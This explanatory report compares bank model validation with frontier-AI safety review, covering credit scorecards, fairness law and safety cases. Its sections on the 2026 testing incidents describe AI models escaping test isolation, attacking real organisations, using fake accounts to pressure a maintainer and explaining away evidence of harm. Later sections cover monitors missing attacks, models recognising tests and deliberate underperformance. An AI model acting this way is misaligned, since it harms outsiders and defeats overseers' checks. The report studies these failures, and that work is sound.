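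Some systems do not fit either category. Aldridge and Krawciw describe 2025 research by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs that learned by trial and error came to earn collusive profits without communicating or being told to collude. A validator looking for a coding error or a forbidden instruction would have found neither.

### How the ranking depends on whose losses count

Banks estimate expected losses on loans by multiplying the chance that a borrower defaults by the amount owed and the share of it that the bank would lose. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this method to AI agents. Their version multiplies the chance of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how far the harm spreads. The result depends heavily on whose losses the bank includes.

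Suppose a bank has $20bn of equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. Failure A is a faulty lending model, with a 2% chance each year of costing the bank $500m. Failure B is a disaster involving a frontier model the bank uses, with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $2tn of harm to the public, but shareholders can lose no more than their $20bn.

| | Chance per year | Total harm | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to shareholders |
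|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 2% | $500m | $10m | $10m |
| Failure B | 1 in 10,000 | $2tn | $200m | $2m |

For shareholders, A is five times as serious as B. If the bank counts everyone's losses, B is twenty times as serious as A. Suppose a control that removes either risk costs $5m a year. Shareholders would gain from removing A but not B, even though removing B is worth forty times its cost for the public as a whole. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and it makes up 99% of the expected harm from B.

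Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, reach a similar conclusion about cyber-attacks. When an attack on one firm can spread to others, each firm spends too little on prevention, and the further the harm could reach, the larger the shortfall. They also argue that monitoring cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. This rests partly on their assumption that a reviewer cannot stop the irreversible action in time, and the numbers in their model are illustrative.

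The calculation above also depends on an invented probability for B. A would be the bigger risk even for the public if the true chance of B were below 1 in 200,000, and B would be the bigger risk even for shareholders if it were above 1 in 2,000. Past experience can't establish that probability, because a century without a disaster is compatible with a yearly chance of almost 3%. The bank can, however, check its 2% estimate for A against many similar past loans.

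The sum also leaves out what other banks do. If they all use the same frontier model, one bank's refusal to use it may hardly change the chance of disaster. Shareholders would also live in the world that B damages, so they would lose more than the value of their shares. And a total in dollars doesn't show who bears the loss. If 10,000 customers each wrongly lose $1,000, the harm is $10m, the same as the expected loss from A, but the bank may lose nothing.

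### The testing incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI models acted against real organisations during security tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and a wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

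In all four incidents, a model was trying to retrieve hidden data in a practice hacking exercise. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misconduct, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, concluding that it had relied too much on the models' own accounts. It now faulted the models for "biased reasoning", meaning that they explained away evidence that the targets were real, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

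The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's researchers restarted the run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

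Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company had the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

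The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests in July, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards (AISI, *Incident Report*). AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two exercises (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

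In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating the people it targeted as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so the problem is probably not specific to one training run.

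Security specialists have offered a less alarming interpretation. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents mainly as containment failures, with lessons already familiar in computer security. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports a suspicion that the disclosures also serve as marketing, and notes that the attacks would not have happened without prompting. The testers had given the models hacking exercises and removed the models' usual safeguards.

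Much of this is right. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But isolation would not have changed what the models would do with access to real systems, and banks intend to give agents that access. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's reply that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", even if nobody could be sure what the model believed. The marketing theory also fits badly with Anthropic's decision to replace an excuse with a harsher assessment of its own product.

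The incidents are better evidence of how agents can misbehave than of how often they do. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000, or roughly 1 in 23,500, whereas Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of AISI's runs. The two organisations used different models and exercises and counted different things, so neither figure is an estimate of how often an agent in a bank would overstep.

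The evidence for adversarial models in Sokol's sense is mixed. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, but in AISI's test Mythos 5 used fake identities to deceive an outsider. A model can evidently also defeat a checker without trying to. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on that reasoning and treated the targets as simulated.

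The incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. In Anthropic's four incidents, each model worked alone, kept to its exercise and showed no sign of any aim beyond it. The incidents make the early steps of the misalignment chain more believable, but they do not show that a model would seek lasting power or resist being switched off, and they cannot be used to estimate the chance of Failure B.

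## How would a bank validator and a responsible-AI reviewer check the same credit model?

Suppose the bank wants to launch the invented credit card scorecard, with *z* = −4 + 2*u* + 0.9*m* and a cut-off of 8%, where *u* is the share of the credit limit in use and *m* is the number of missed payments. A validator wants to know whether the estimates are good enough to lend on, while a responsible-AI reviewer looks at how the decisions will affect applicants.

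### The validator's review

The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 describes most of the steps below. The guidance is not binding, but supervisors can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

| Step | Document | What would make the model fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Record of the model's owner, purpose and users | Nobody will take responsibility for it |
| Ranking by materiality | Rating, with reasons | Nothing yet, but too low a rating leads to a weak review |
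| Conceptual soundness | Assessment of the design and assumptions | An assumption is false for many applicants |
| Data checks | Data quality report | The data describe a different kind of borrower |
| Comparison with a rival model | Benchmark report | A simple rival predicts much better |
| Outcomes analysis | Comparison of predicted and actual defaults | Defaults are far above the prediction |
| Findings | Validation report, with a deadline for each repair | The developers cannot repair a serious fault |
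| Approval with limits | Signed approval that lists the permitted uses | The bank cannot keep to the limits |
| Monitoring | Regular performance reports | Results stay outside the agreed range |

If the scorecard will decide $2bn of card lending, staff will rank it as highly material and give it the full review. If the bank is only trying it on 500 customers, staff may rank it as immaterial and then need only list it and watch whether its use grows.

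The validator judges conceptual soundness by working out what the formula implies about people. Each missed payment adds 0.9 to *z*, which multiplies the odds of default by about 2.5. A sixth missed payment probably doesn't matter as much as the first, but this flaw is harmless because the bank refuses anyone with two or more missed payments.

The formula does much worse with people who have never borrowed. Because they have used none of their limit and missed no payments, it treats them as if they had a perfect record and estimates their chance of default at 1.8%, the lowest it can produce.

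The data checks would probably reveal that someone caused the problem by entering a zero wherever a credit history was missing. The validator also compares the developers' sample with current applicants and checks whether the sample includes data from a recession. The sample doesn't show how refused applicants would have behaved, and this gap is hard to fill because the bank has repayment records only for people it accepted.

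Engineers can introduce errors when they turn a good formula into live software. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes an artificial scorecard built with deliberate faults to test AI assistants for validators. In one version, the live software used the wrong weight for applicants close to their credit limit. An applicant with a 15.7% chance of default was scored at 7.2%, which turned a refusal into an approval.

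A subtler fault put applicants who had used exactly 80% of their limit into the wrong band and understated their chance of default by 4.6 percentage points. The faulty software still correctly refused them, so a tester who compared only the final decisions would have missed the fault.

Next the validator builds a second model, perhaps a more flexible machine-learning one, and compares how well the two rank people by risk. A common measure is how often a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing would score 50%. If the scorecard scores 74% and the second model 76%, the bank might sensibly keep the scorecard because staff can explain it. If the second model scores 85%, the scorecard misses something important. Good ranking is not enough, because if every estimate were half the true figure, the ranking would be the same but the bank would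 lose far more than it expected.

Outcomes analysis can catch this kind of error. In another of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test cases, the developer described the scorecard's accuracy as acceptable, but one group of customers had 45 defaults where the model predicted 20. If the prediction were right and defaults were independent, the count would usually fall between about 11 and 29. A recession could also explain the excess, because many borrowers lose their jobs at once, so a validator would check whether defaults had risen in other groups too.

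For the bank's own scorecard, the obvious group to check is past customers who had no credit history when they applied. The formula predicts 18 defaults per 1,000 of these customers, but suppose the records show 60.

This is a serious finding, but the scorecard works well for everyone else. The bank might approve it only for applicants with at least a year of credit history and give the developers a deadline to fix it for those with less. The lending department may resist, since it could lose customers under this limit. Under SR 26-2, a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

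Defaults take months to appear, so monitoring also tracks who is applying. Imagine that the developers' sample was 50% low-risk, 30% medium-risk and 20% high-risk, and that this month's applicants are 35%, 35% and 30%. Many banks calculate a population stability index, which adds up

(*a* − *b*) × ln(*a* / *b*)

across the bands, where *a* is the new share and *b* the old one. Here the total is about 0.10. By a common rule of thumb, a figure below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 calls for a serious review, so the bank should start asking why its applicants have changed.

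### What backtesting can prove

Outcomes analysis works best when a model makes many forecasts and the results arrive quickly. One example is the value-at-risk (VaR) model used by trading desks. If a desk's one-day VaR is $10m at 99% confidence, it should lose more than $10m on only about one trading day in a hundred. To backtest the model, a validator counts the "exceptions", which are days when the loss was larger than VaR. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average.

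The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, sorts the results into three zones. The table shows the probability of each zone, assuming exceptions are independent.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if exceptions are twice as common as they should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3% |

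An accurate model lands outside the green zone about 11% of the time by chance. Regulators therefore look for an explanation when a model is in the yellow zone, and usually make the bank hold more capital. They presume that a model in the red zone is wrong, which is reasonable because an accurate model lands there only about once in 4,000 tests.

A green result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that is wrong twice as often as it should be still has a 44% chance of passing. Counting exceptions also ignores their size. The trading model described earlier leaves out a 2% chance each year of a loss big enough to close the bank. In 49 years out of 50 that loss doesn't happen, and when it does, it counts as a single exception.

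A scorecard's results arrive much more slowly, because the bank has to wait a year or more to learn which borrowers defaulted. Even if it has 10,000 borrowers, they all live through the same economy, and ten years of data might not include a single recession. To get 250 results for a forecast about whole years, such as its losses in the worst year of a century, the bank would have to wait 250 years.

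The bank can see when a borrower fails to repay, but it rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### The responsible-AI reviewer's review

A responsible-AI reviewer is particularly concerned about those wrongly refused applicants. The review starts with an impact assessment, a written account of who the system affects, how it could hurt them and what the bank will do about it. A refused applicant might turn to a more expensive lender, or go without the car repair that would let them keep a job. Approval can also harm people who borrow more than they can repay. The reviewer would hold up the launch if nobody at the bank could explain how an applicant can get a wrong decision corrected.

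The reviewer then tests the scorecard's decisions by group. US rules generally stop lenders from asking credit card applicants about their race, so reviewers often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds some error. If the bank would approve 60% of majority applicants and 45% of minority applicants, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, below the "four-fifths" benchmark of 0.8. The bank would need to approve 48% of minority applicants to reach the benchmark.

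The four-fifths benchmark comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines and has no special authority in lending. With only 20 applicants in each group, 12 and 9 approvals would also give a ratio of 0.75, but a difference of three people could easily be luck. The benchmark can also miss large gaps. A bank that approves 98% of one group and 90% of the other passes with a ratio of 0.92, even though it refuses applicants in the second group five times as often. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, and the reviewer would want to know which part of the scorecard causes it.

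US lenders must also tell refused applicants the main reasons, which is easy with a simple formula. The applicant who has used half their limit and missed one payment has about an 11% chance of default. The half-used limit adds 1.0 to *z* and the missed payment adds 0.9, so the notice should give both reasons. The notice would be more helpful if it also included what would have changed the result. With 32% of the limit in use, the estimate would have been just under 8%, and without the missed payment it would have been below 5%. A machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs may predict a little better, but its decisions are much harder to explain this way.

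The explanation is most useful if the applicant can act on it. For example, the payment may have been late because the bank's own website was down. The reviewer therefore checks that applicants can reach a person who can correct the record and reverse the decision. A log of these appeals is also useful to the validator, because if the same kind of error recurs, it has probably affected many people who never appealed.

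Much of this goes into a model card, a short document that sets out what a model is for, what it is not for, and how well it performs for different groups. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A validation report contains some of the same information, but is usually confidential and written for colleagues and examiners.

The reviewer may also consult people the scorecard will affect, such as debt advisers, community groups and past applicants, who may know things the bank's data do not include. For example, recent immigrants could explain that they have paid rent on time for years but have never been able to get a credit card. The reviewer should record what the bank changed in response.

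### Why two fair-sounding tests can conflict

When two groups default at different rates, a useful credit model cannot both approve them at the same rate and make mistakes equally often in each. Equalizing approval rates would therefore fix a low approval ratio but leave unequal error rates, which people also expect a fair model to avoid.

In another invented example, 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. 100 applicants in group A and 200 in group B would default. The table compares two ways of treating group B.

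| | Group A | Group B with equal error rates | Group B with equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 650 (65%) | 600 (60%) | 650 (65%) |
| Repayers approved | 630 of 900 (70%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |
| Defaulters approved | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Defaults among those approved | 3.1% | 6.7% | 7.7% |

With equal error rates, the bank approves 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. It still approves fewer people from group B, because that group has more defaulters. To raise group B's approval rate to 65%, the bank has to approve 50 more people from it. Each of them is either a repayer or a defaulter, so at least one of the group's error rates must change.

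This is true in general. If *d* is the share of a group that would default, and the bank approves a share *a* of repayers and *b* of defaulters, its approval rate is

(1 − *d*)*a* + *db*

If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, the gap in approval rates is (*d*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)(*a* − *b*), which here is 0.1 × 0.5, or five percentage points. The gap disappears only if the groups default equally often or if *a* equals *b*. In the second case, the bank approves defaulters as readily as repayers, so the model is useless.

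The last row of the table applies a third standard of fairness, that the same decision should imply the same risk in both groups, and neither policy meets it. The argument over COMPAS, the reoffending tool, was partly about this standard. ProPublica found that the tool's errors were unequal for Black and white defendants, and the tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues then proved that, outside special cases, no tool can meet both standards when groups reoffend at different rates.

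A lender can't decide which standard to use by arithmetic alone. Moving group B from equal error rates to equal approval rates gives credit to 40 more people who would repay it and 10 more who would default. Someone who thinks group B defaults more often because other lenders overcharge it may think the change is worthwhile, even though the 10 borrowers who default could be worse off for having received the loan.

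The bank can also measure approval rates on the day it makes its decisions, but to measure error rates it would have to know which refused applicants would have repaid. It therefore relies on estimates, or on records of how those applicants repaid other lenders. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap may avoid much of the conflict.

### The law on credit models

In the US, a ratio of 0.75 used to raise a clear legal question, because a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. For decades, federal regulators recognised "disparate impact" under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes this as liability for policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

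The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Act, removed this liability in April 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) quotes the new wording, under which the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". "Effects test" is another name for disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July, but the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its examinations and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). It now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An examiner following this approach would probably not object to the scorecard, since it uses no data on race and nobody designed it to exclude anyone.

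Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in Washington in May. The plaintiffs include companies that help lenders find and reduce bias in their models, so those companies have a commercial interest in the result. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October.

The main dispute is whether the credit law bans only intentional discrimination. The CFPB argues that it does, and contrasts it with the Fair Housing Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. The plaintiffs in Washington reply that the law allows disparate-impact claims and that the CFPB had no authority to remove them. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually, and says the conservative majority may well side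 with the CFPB because the credit law lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027.

Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also applies to them. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has interpreted the Act to allow disparate-impact claims. The housing department has proposed removing its disparate-impact regulation (Federal Register, 2026), but that would not overturn the Court's decision. A ratio of 0.75 could therefore still support a federal claim against a mortgage model, even though the CFPB would not pursue the same ratio in a credit card model.

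On 17 September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A bank that lends nationwide may well keep running group tests because of state law alone.

The four-fifths benchmark is losing its official status in employment law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the hiring guidelines it comes from rely on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A reviewer can still calculate the ratio,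 but will find it harder to defend 0.8 to a sceptical manager as an official standard.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. Before first using the system, a lender must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, including who might be harmed and how they can complain. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. A bank that builds its own model has both the developer's and the lender's duties.

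The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Whether the Act covers a formula as simple as this scorecard is also debatable, because the scorecard uses a statistical method called logistic regression, and the Commission's guidelines exclude some uses of that method.

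European lenders already have related duties under data protection law. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score itself can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. People can then contest the result and ask for a human review.

### What each reviewer would catch and miss

The validator is more likely than the responsible-AI reviewer to find a wrong weight in the live software. If the error lets through risky applicants from both groups at similar rates, the approval ratio hardly changes, so the reviewer's test looks normal. The reviewer would probably also miss the gradual change in who applies, unless it affected one group more than the other.

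The reviewer is more likely than the validator to notice when an accurate model causes harm. One of Ahmadi Achachlouei's planted faults shows how a validator could overlook such harm. A study of the applicants' districts counted the applicants from each district, but did not show which groups they belonged to or how using the district affected approvals. The routine automated tests did not flag the omission. Someone would have to notice that the important figures were missing, because the ones in the study could all be correct.

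Some faults become clear only when the two reviewers compare their findings. The validator limited the scorecard to applicants with at least a year of credit history. Suppose the lending department applied this limit by refusing everyone else. Without the limit, the bank would have approved 62% of majority applicants and 53% of minority applicants, a ratio of 0.85. But 2% of majority applicants and 8% of minority applicants had no credit history, perhaps because more minority applicants had recently moved to the country. Refusing them cut the approval rates to 60% and 45%, which produced the ratio of 0.75.

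The validator was right that the scorecard badly underestimated these applicants' risk, but might never learn whom the limit excluded. The reviewer could see who had lost out, but might propose lifting the limit, and the bank would then go back to expecting 18 defaults in 1,000 when 60 occur. That 6% default rate is still below the bank's 8% cut-off, so the bank could have kept lending to these applicants as a group, as long as it planned for the higher losses. It could also ask the developers to score them on other evidence, such as rent payments, but the validator would then have to check a new model.

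## How do frontier researchers decide whether a model is safe enough to use?

Staff at a frontier laboratory have to argue from tests, before anything goes wrong, that a model is safe enough to use, because nobody can allow the harms they fear most to happen even once. A bank can wait for results and check its scorecard against the later behaviour of thousands of borrowers.

### From a threshold to a release

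OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different names for the steps, and sometimes repeat or combine them, but the sequence is much the same.

| Step | Question | What could hold up the model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Which abilities would make severe harm much easier? | Nothing yet, since the company sets the threshold in advance |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Does the model have those abilities? | It reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready |
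| Conduct tests | Does the model deceive, cheat or get round restrictions? | Serious or frequent misconduct |
| Safeguard tests | Can an attacker, or the model itself, defeat the controls? | A reliable way past them |
| Safety case or risk report | Does the evidence support the claim that the risk is acceptable? | A gap in the argument |
| Outside review | Do independent experts agree? | Serious criticism, if the company acts on it |
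| Release decision | Who may use the model, and within what limits? | The company's leaders refuse |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. The company will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also control the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Google DeepMind's thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

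In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already paused its largest planned training run in August while it improved its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). At the time, the evidence about Astra was only preliminary, but another OpenAI research model had recently broken out of a test environment. OpenAI has since released Astra, because reaching a threshold in its framework triggers stronger safeguards and does not ban the model.

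Evaluators check whether a model has reached a threshold by trying to draw out its full ability, which they call elicitation. They give it good tools and let it try several times, since a real attacker can usually try again. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will probably fail a single test, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Evaluations also become less useful once a model gets nearly everything right. The test is then "saturated", and evaluators can no longer tell how far the model's ability extends. A perfect score on an easier test doesn't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, whereas a low score on a hard test is good evidence that it hasn't.

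Conduct tests measure what a model tends to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a model's three stages: research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests it for particular faults, such as getting round security restrictions. It also recreates its staff's past programming sessions to see how the new model would behave.

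The safeguards change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm. Staff and customers need a model that can reach the outside world, so after the research stage the company depends more on the model's behavior and on classifiers, which are smaller programs that block dangerous requests or actions.

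Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The gap affected the company's assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

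### Which steps are binding

Most of these steps began as voluntary promises. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so the law mainly holds companies to promises they wrote themselves. The EU's AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents.

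OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* matches the company's procedures to both laws. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but only those internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) noted when it announced the document in May that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires.

No US law now in force requires a laboratory to get a regulator's permission or pass an outside review before releasing a model. A company in the US must therefore make a safety case only if it has promised one in its published framework. OpenAI has asked Congress for national requirements based on what models can do.

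### How a safety case works

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. The writer divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can check. The reviewer then looks for rebuttals, which are ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is accurate.

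Here is a short invented example for an agent that writes software for a laboratory's own staff.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staff can use the agent for three months with very little risk that it will send confidential files outside the company |
| Argument | A leak requires two failures: the agent tries to send a file, and the monitoring system does not stop it in time |
| Evidence on the agent | It made no attempt in 1,000 simulated work sessions |
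| Evidence on the monitoring | Testers made another agent try to leak files 200 times, and the monitoring stopped 190 of the attempts |
| Possible rebuttal | The agent may have recognised the simulated sessions, and may choose the same methods that worked in the other ten attempts |

Suppose the agent tries to leak a file in at most 0.3% of sessions, and the monitoring misses 5% of attempts. Multiplying the two gives at most 0.015%, or 150 leaks in a million sessions. But this is only right if the agent's attempts are no harder to catch than the testers' were. If the agent always used a method that the monitoring misses, the monitoring would catch none of its attempts, and there could be 3,000 leaks.

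The claim that monitoring works "in time" also needs evidence. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for two and a half hours. Monitoring like this might be good enough against a slow leak, but it would be too slow to stop an agent from sending out a single file, which can take seconds.

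A laboratory can argue that a model is unable to cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not try to cause it. The first argument is the easiest to test. Researchers at Google DeepMind used it in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was too poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation to do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and laboratories then have to rely on the other two, which are harder to prove.

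OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in the autumn of 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it called for structured safety documents before a laboratory continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because a model may gain unexpected abilities at each new level, which makes it harder to analyse than an aircraft. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases alongside its reviews between stages. It can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is too weak.

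A safety case can also give false comfort, as older industries have learned. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the fault that probably caused the fire. An AI company that writes a safety case for its own product faces the same temptation to assume the product is safe, and it also has a launch date approaching. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who is as free to disagree as a bank's validator.

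### What a thousand clean tests can prove

Many safety cases depend on a model passing a large number of tests without a failure. If the model fails independently with probability *p* on each test, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The highest failure rate that is still plausible is the one at which the tests would produce no failures 5% of the time. With 1,000 tests, that rate is about 0.3%. A higher rate would produce no failures less often, so statisticians say they are 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly the same answer.

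A rate of 0.3% still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. That may be acceptable if a failure is a clumsy answer from a chatbot, but not if it is an agent deleting a customer's records. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses, the laboratory would need about three million tests without a failure. If each long test of an agent cost $10, the total would be $30m, and the laboratory might have to repeat the tests after a single improvement to the model.

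The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the laboratory got its 1,000 tests by running 50 situations 20 times each. If the model nearly always behaves the same way when a situation is repeated, the laboratory has learned little more than it would from 50 tests, and the limit rises to almost 6%.

In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), who work at a bank and an insurer, discuss these problems from the customer's side. They propose running the same request many times and recording how the answers vary. They accept that rare events may never appear in the sample, and that a customer cannot verify that runs of a closed model are independent.

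More tests will not help if they leave out something that happens in real use. For example, 5% of real requests might mix two languages, which nobody thought to test. If the model fails on a tenth of those, it will fail 5,000 times in a million uses, even if it never fails on anything else. The 0.3% limit was correct only for the kinds of requests in the tests, so the laboratory was wrong to apply it to all requests.

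### Models that recognise tests

A model may also detect when it is being tested, which frontier researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 90% of 1,000 tests, only about 100 can reveal a failure, and there is a 13% chance that none will. If it recognises 99%, that chance rises to 82%. In either case, a laboratory that saw no failures would report an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, when the true rate in use is nearly seven times as high.

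Models have been able to tell tests from real conversations fairly well for some time. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed several models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations. They graded the answers with the kind of score used to measure how well a credit model ranks borrowers, where guessing gets 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, compared with 92% for a group of people.

Recognizing a test can also change how a model behaves. In another 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model was more likely to notice that it was being tested, and the researchers found that noticing made covert actions less common, so they could not be sure how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

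AISI had a similar problem in October 2026, when it replayed the July exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In Anthropic's testing incidents, they explained away signs that their targets were real.

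A model that recognises a test of dangerous knowledge might also give wrong answers on purpose and so stay below the threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers test recognition and deliberate underperformance separately in its assessment of chemical and biological weapons. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developers' work, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR thought several of the supporting claims needed more analysis and experiments, and it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

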